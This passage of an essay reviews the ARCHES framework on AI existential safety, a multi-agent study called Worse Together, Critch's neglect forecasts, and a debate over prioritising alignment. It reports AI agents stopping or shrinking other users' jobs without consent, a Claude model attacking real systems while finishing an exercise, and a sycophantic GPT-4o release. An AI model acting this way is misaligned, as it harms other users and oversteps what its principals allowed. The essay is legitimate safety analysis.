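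The scenarios had four settings: researchers sharing a computing budget, programmers trying to get corrections accepted before a deadline, patients seeking urgent appointments at a full clinic, and people placing a group order or booking. The researchers tested up to five models in each. These are the results for two Claude models, with agents that could send messages:

| Setting | Opus 5, one agent for all | Opus 5, separate agents | Sonnet 5, one agent for all | Sonnet 5, separate agents |
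|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Code corrections | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic, each patient's facts given in one call | 83% | 71% | 89% | 85% |
| Clinic, facts spread over several calls | 85% | 70% | 60% | 45% |

The budget and code figures are percentages of the best achievable value. The clinic figures are the share of urgent patients who got an appointment in time without causing a routine patient to lose theirs.

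With the computing budget, many agents in large teams did nothing. In teams of four, 66% of Sonnet 5 agents acted, but in teams of sixteen only 10% did, or fewer than two per team. The GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other people's jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 never did. Runs with this interference usually scored higher, so a good group score could hide harm to one user.

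In each group order, one person made a particular request. For instance, a man with coeliac disease wanted two plain side dishes so that the budget would feed his colleagues properly. The coordinator honoured such requests about twice as often as separate agents did. The agent that placed the order had almost always been sent the request, but the message had reached its context before it ordered in only 47% to 67% of cases.

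More communication did not always help. Opus 5 agents in the clinic succeeded 81% of the time without messages and 69.5% of the time with them. Agents without messages could still read shared patient notes and the calendar, which may have been enough.

Each setting had a fairly simple remedy. Adding a team lead who was told to rank jobs by value lifted the Claude teams above the coordinator in groups of four and eight. In the clinic, stricter booking instructions raised Opus 5 teams from 70.5% to 95.3%. That beat the coordinator's 84.3%, but the coordinator had not received those instructions. For the group orders, putting one agent in charge of checkout hardly helped. Blocking checkout until the agent had read its messages helped much more. With that block, 73% of the failed Opus 5 runs honoured the request, compared with 45.5% when the researchers simply reran them.

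This is good evidence for the third premise on a small scale, because agents that could handle each request still served people badly when they had to share. However, the coordinator is often not a realistic alternative, because rival companies would not want to reveal their plans to the same agent. The conflicts were also mild and left room for compromise, so the experiments provide little evidence about agents whose users are determined opponents.

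### Preparing in advance or repairing afterwards

Researchers devised the remedies in *Worse Together* after watching the agents fail. That works for a task like ordering dinner, which can be tried again, but the fourth premise matters most for failures that allow no second attempt.

As grounds for optimism, Critch and Krueger cite the Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, which countries signed in 1987, 14 years after scientists discovered the danger. As grounds for pessimism, they cite the stock market "flash crash" of 2010, which grew out of competing automated trading systems. They recommend preparation as a value judgement, without predicting whether optimism or pessimism will prove right, so the absence of a multi/multi catastrophe since 2020 doesn't refute them. The ozone example is only mildly reassuring, since a response that took as long would come in 2034,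 14 years after ARCHES was published.

In the follow-up post, Critch explains how technical work could help governments. Politicians find it hard to demand something that companies can call impossible, but the demand looks reasonable if researchers have already shown that it can be done. Critch calls this anticipating, legitimising and fulfilling governance demands.

Koen Holtman, who had worked for a medical equipment company, replied that much oversight needs no new technology. Makers of medical equipment must document how they develop and test a product, and a regulator can inspect the records and keep the product off the market. Governments could apply the same rules to AI companies.

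Events have partly supported Holtman. Europe and California could set their compute thresholds without any new technology, but the thresholds soon became less effective as training became more efficient. Laws can evidently be passed before the technical work is done, but they may not stay useful for long without it.

### Critch's forecasts for 2030

Critch also scored ten areas of AI research for neglect in 2015, 2020 and 2030. Neglect here means how far technical progress falls short of what Critch thinks is needed, so a fashionable area can still be neglected. A score of 0 means no neglect and 10 the most. Averaging Critch's scores by category gives:

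| Category | Areas, with forecasts for 2030 | Average for 2020 | Average for 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No humans, one system | Robustness to changed conditions 1, agent foundations 7 | 5.5 | 4.0 |
| No humans, several systems | Multi-agent reinforcement learning 0 | 4.0 | 0.0 |
| Single/single | Preference learning 0, interpretability 2, human–robot interaction 3, avoiding side effects 4 | 4.0 | 2.25 |
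| Multi/single | Fairness 2, computational social choice 4 | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| Multi/multi | Accountability 5 | 7.0 | 5.0 |

*Agent foundations* is the mathematical study of what it means to be an agent, and *computational social choice* is the study of how algorithms can help groups make decisions.

Among the areas that involve people, the average forecast rises from 2.25 for single/single delegation to 3.0 for multi/single and 5.0 for multi/multi. This fits the worry behind ARCHES, but the averages are weak evidence because they combine one person's subjective scores, and the multi/multi figure comes from a single area. No area covers single/multi delegation, which has eight directions in ARCHES. Agent foundations, which involves no humans, has the highest score for 2030.

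The areas also don't match the ARCHES directions. Preference learning is close to Direction 6, but computational social choice overlaps with several directions about committees, and accountability is much broader than Direction 26. The averages therefore can't show which directions researchers neglected.

The zero for multi-agent reinforcement learning, which trains several AI systems together by trial and error, reflects Critch's expectation that companies would want groups of cooperating machines and would fund the research. He expected work that helps people govern those machines to remain neglected.

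With four years to go until 2030, Critch seems to have predicted where attention would go better than how much progress it would bring. Companies have invested in teams of agents, but there is still no good theory of when such teams are safe. A neglect score of zero for this area would be fair only if little progress was needed, which Critch may have believed, since he rated its value to existential safety 2 out of 10. Interpretability also became popular, as he expected, but nobody can inspect a large model and rule out danger, so the area would need a lot of progress by 2030 to merit a neglect score of 2.

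Accountability has moved in the expected direction. In 2020, Critch complained that almost no public rules governed dangerous experiments inside technology companies, whereas drug companies need permission to develop viruses and must accept outside audits. Reporting laws have since filled part of that gap, but they are evidence of political progress rather than the technical progress that the score was about.

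### Whether alignment should come first

Critch gave preference learning 1 out of 10 for its value to existential safety, and thought progress in alignment was generally unhelpful except for what researchers learn from it. He argued that companies would pay for the work anyway, and that success would lead them to release powerful systems sooner, leaving less time for treaties. Several researchers objected in the replies to his post.

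Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, questioned the claim about earlier releases. Critch treated reliability as almost the only thing that determines when a company releases a system. If a company always waits for a reliability score of 90, better alignment lets it release the system sooner but doesn't make the released system more reliable. Christiano thought companies weigh several qualities together. Suppose a company releases a system when its scores for reliability and speed add up to 150. If better alignment raises reliability from 80 to 90, the company can release the system with a speed of 60 instead of 70, and the public gets a more reliable system.

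OpenAI's release of the sycophantic GPT-4o update despite some testers' doubts fits Christiano's account better, though one case doesn't settle how companies usually decide.

Christiano also thought existing institutions could handle much of what remained. In his view, a method that aligns an AI system with a person could align one with a company or a government, and systems that represent individuals could take part in markets and democracies. He wanted to know which of the remaining risks technical research could reduce. He thought improving institutions directly was one of the most important things anyone could do, but doubted that computer scientists were the best people to do it.

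Critch answered that giving everyone a more powerful agent does not make society healthier. He said agents also need to fit into society, meaning that other people can see what the agents are doing and that it is fair. Otherwise, disputes over the agents' actions could create instability and competitive pressure. He attributed more of his estimated risk to problems like these than to individual systems that disobey their makers or users.

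Rohin Shah, who wrote the *Alignment Newsletter*, disagreed with this ranking. Shah put the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI systems pursuing the wrong goals at 10% if nobody worked specifically to prevent it. That figure already allowed for companies' strong incentives to solve the problem. Shah was also much more optimistic than Critch that ordinary governance would cope with the rest.

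Another commenter, Nisan, argued that work on groups may depend on alignment. An AI system that helps two people draft a contract within a policy written by a third must first be able to do what each of them wants. Vanessa Kosoy pointed out that the right priority depends on how fast each kind of work would progress by itself, how hard it is, and how bad it would be if AI served only a small elite. Kosoy was not convinced by Critch's case for putting work on society as a whole first.

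Since then, commercial incentives have produced useful assistants but not dependable alignment. Claude Mythos 5 attacked real systems while trying to finish an exercise, and Sequent's founders left established groups because they thought work on alignment was going badly. This counts against Critch's low rating of alignment work. It counts less against ARCHES, which declined to rank the directions and never claimed that alignment would be solved on its own.

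*Worse Together* weakens the case for leaving the rest to existing institutions. Agents serving individual users did poorly with a clinic calendar and a shared budget, both ordinary ways for people to divide scarce resources. The paper also gives a small answer to Christiano's question about technical research. Putting someone in charge, which is how people often deal with such problems, helped with the computing budget but not with the group orders, which needed a change to the ordering software.
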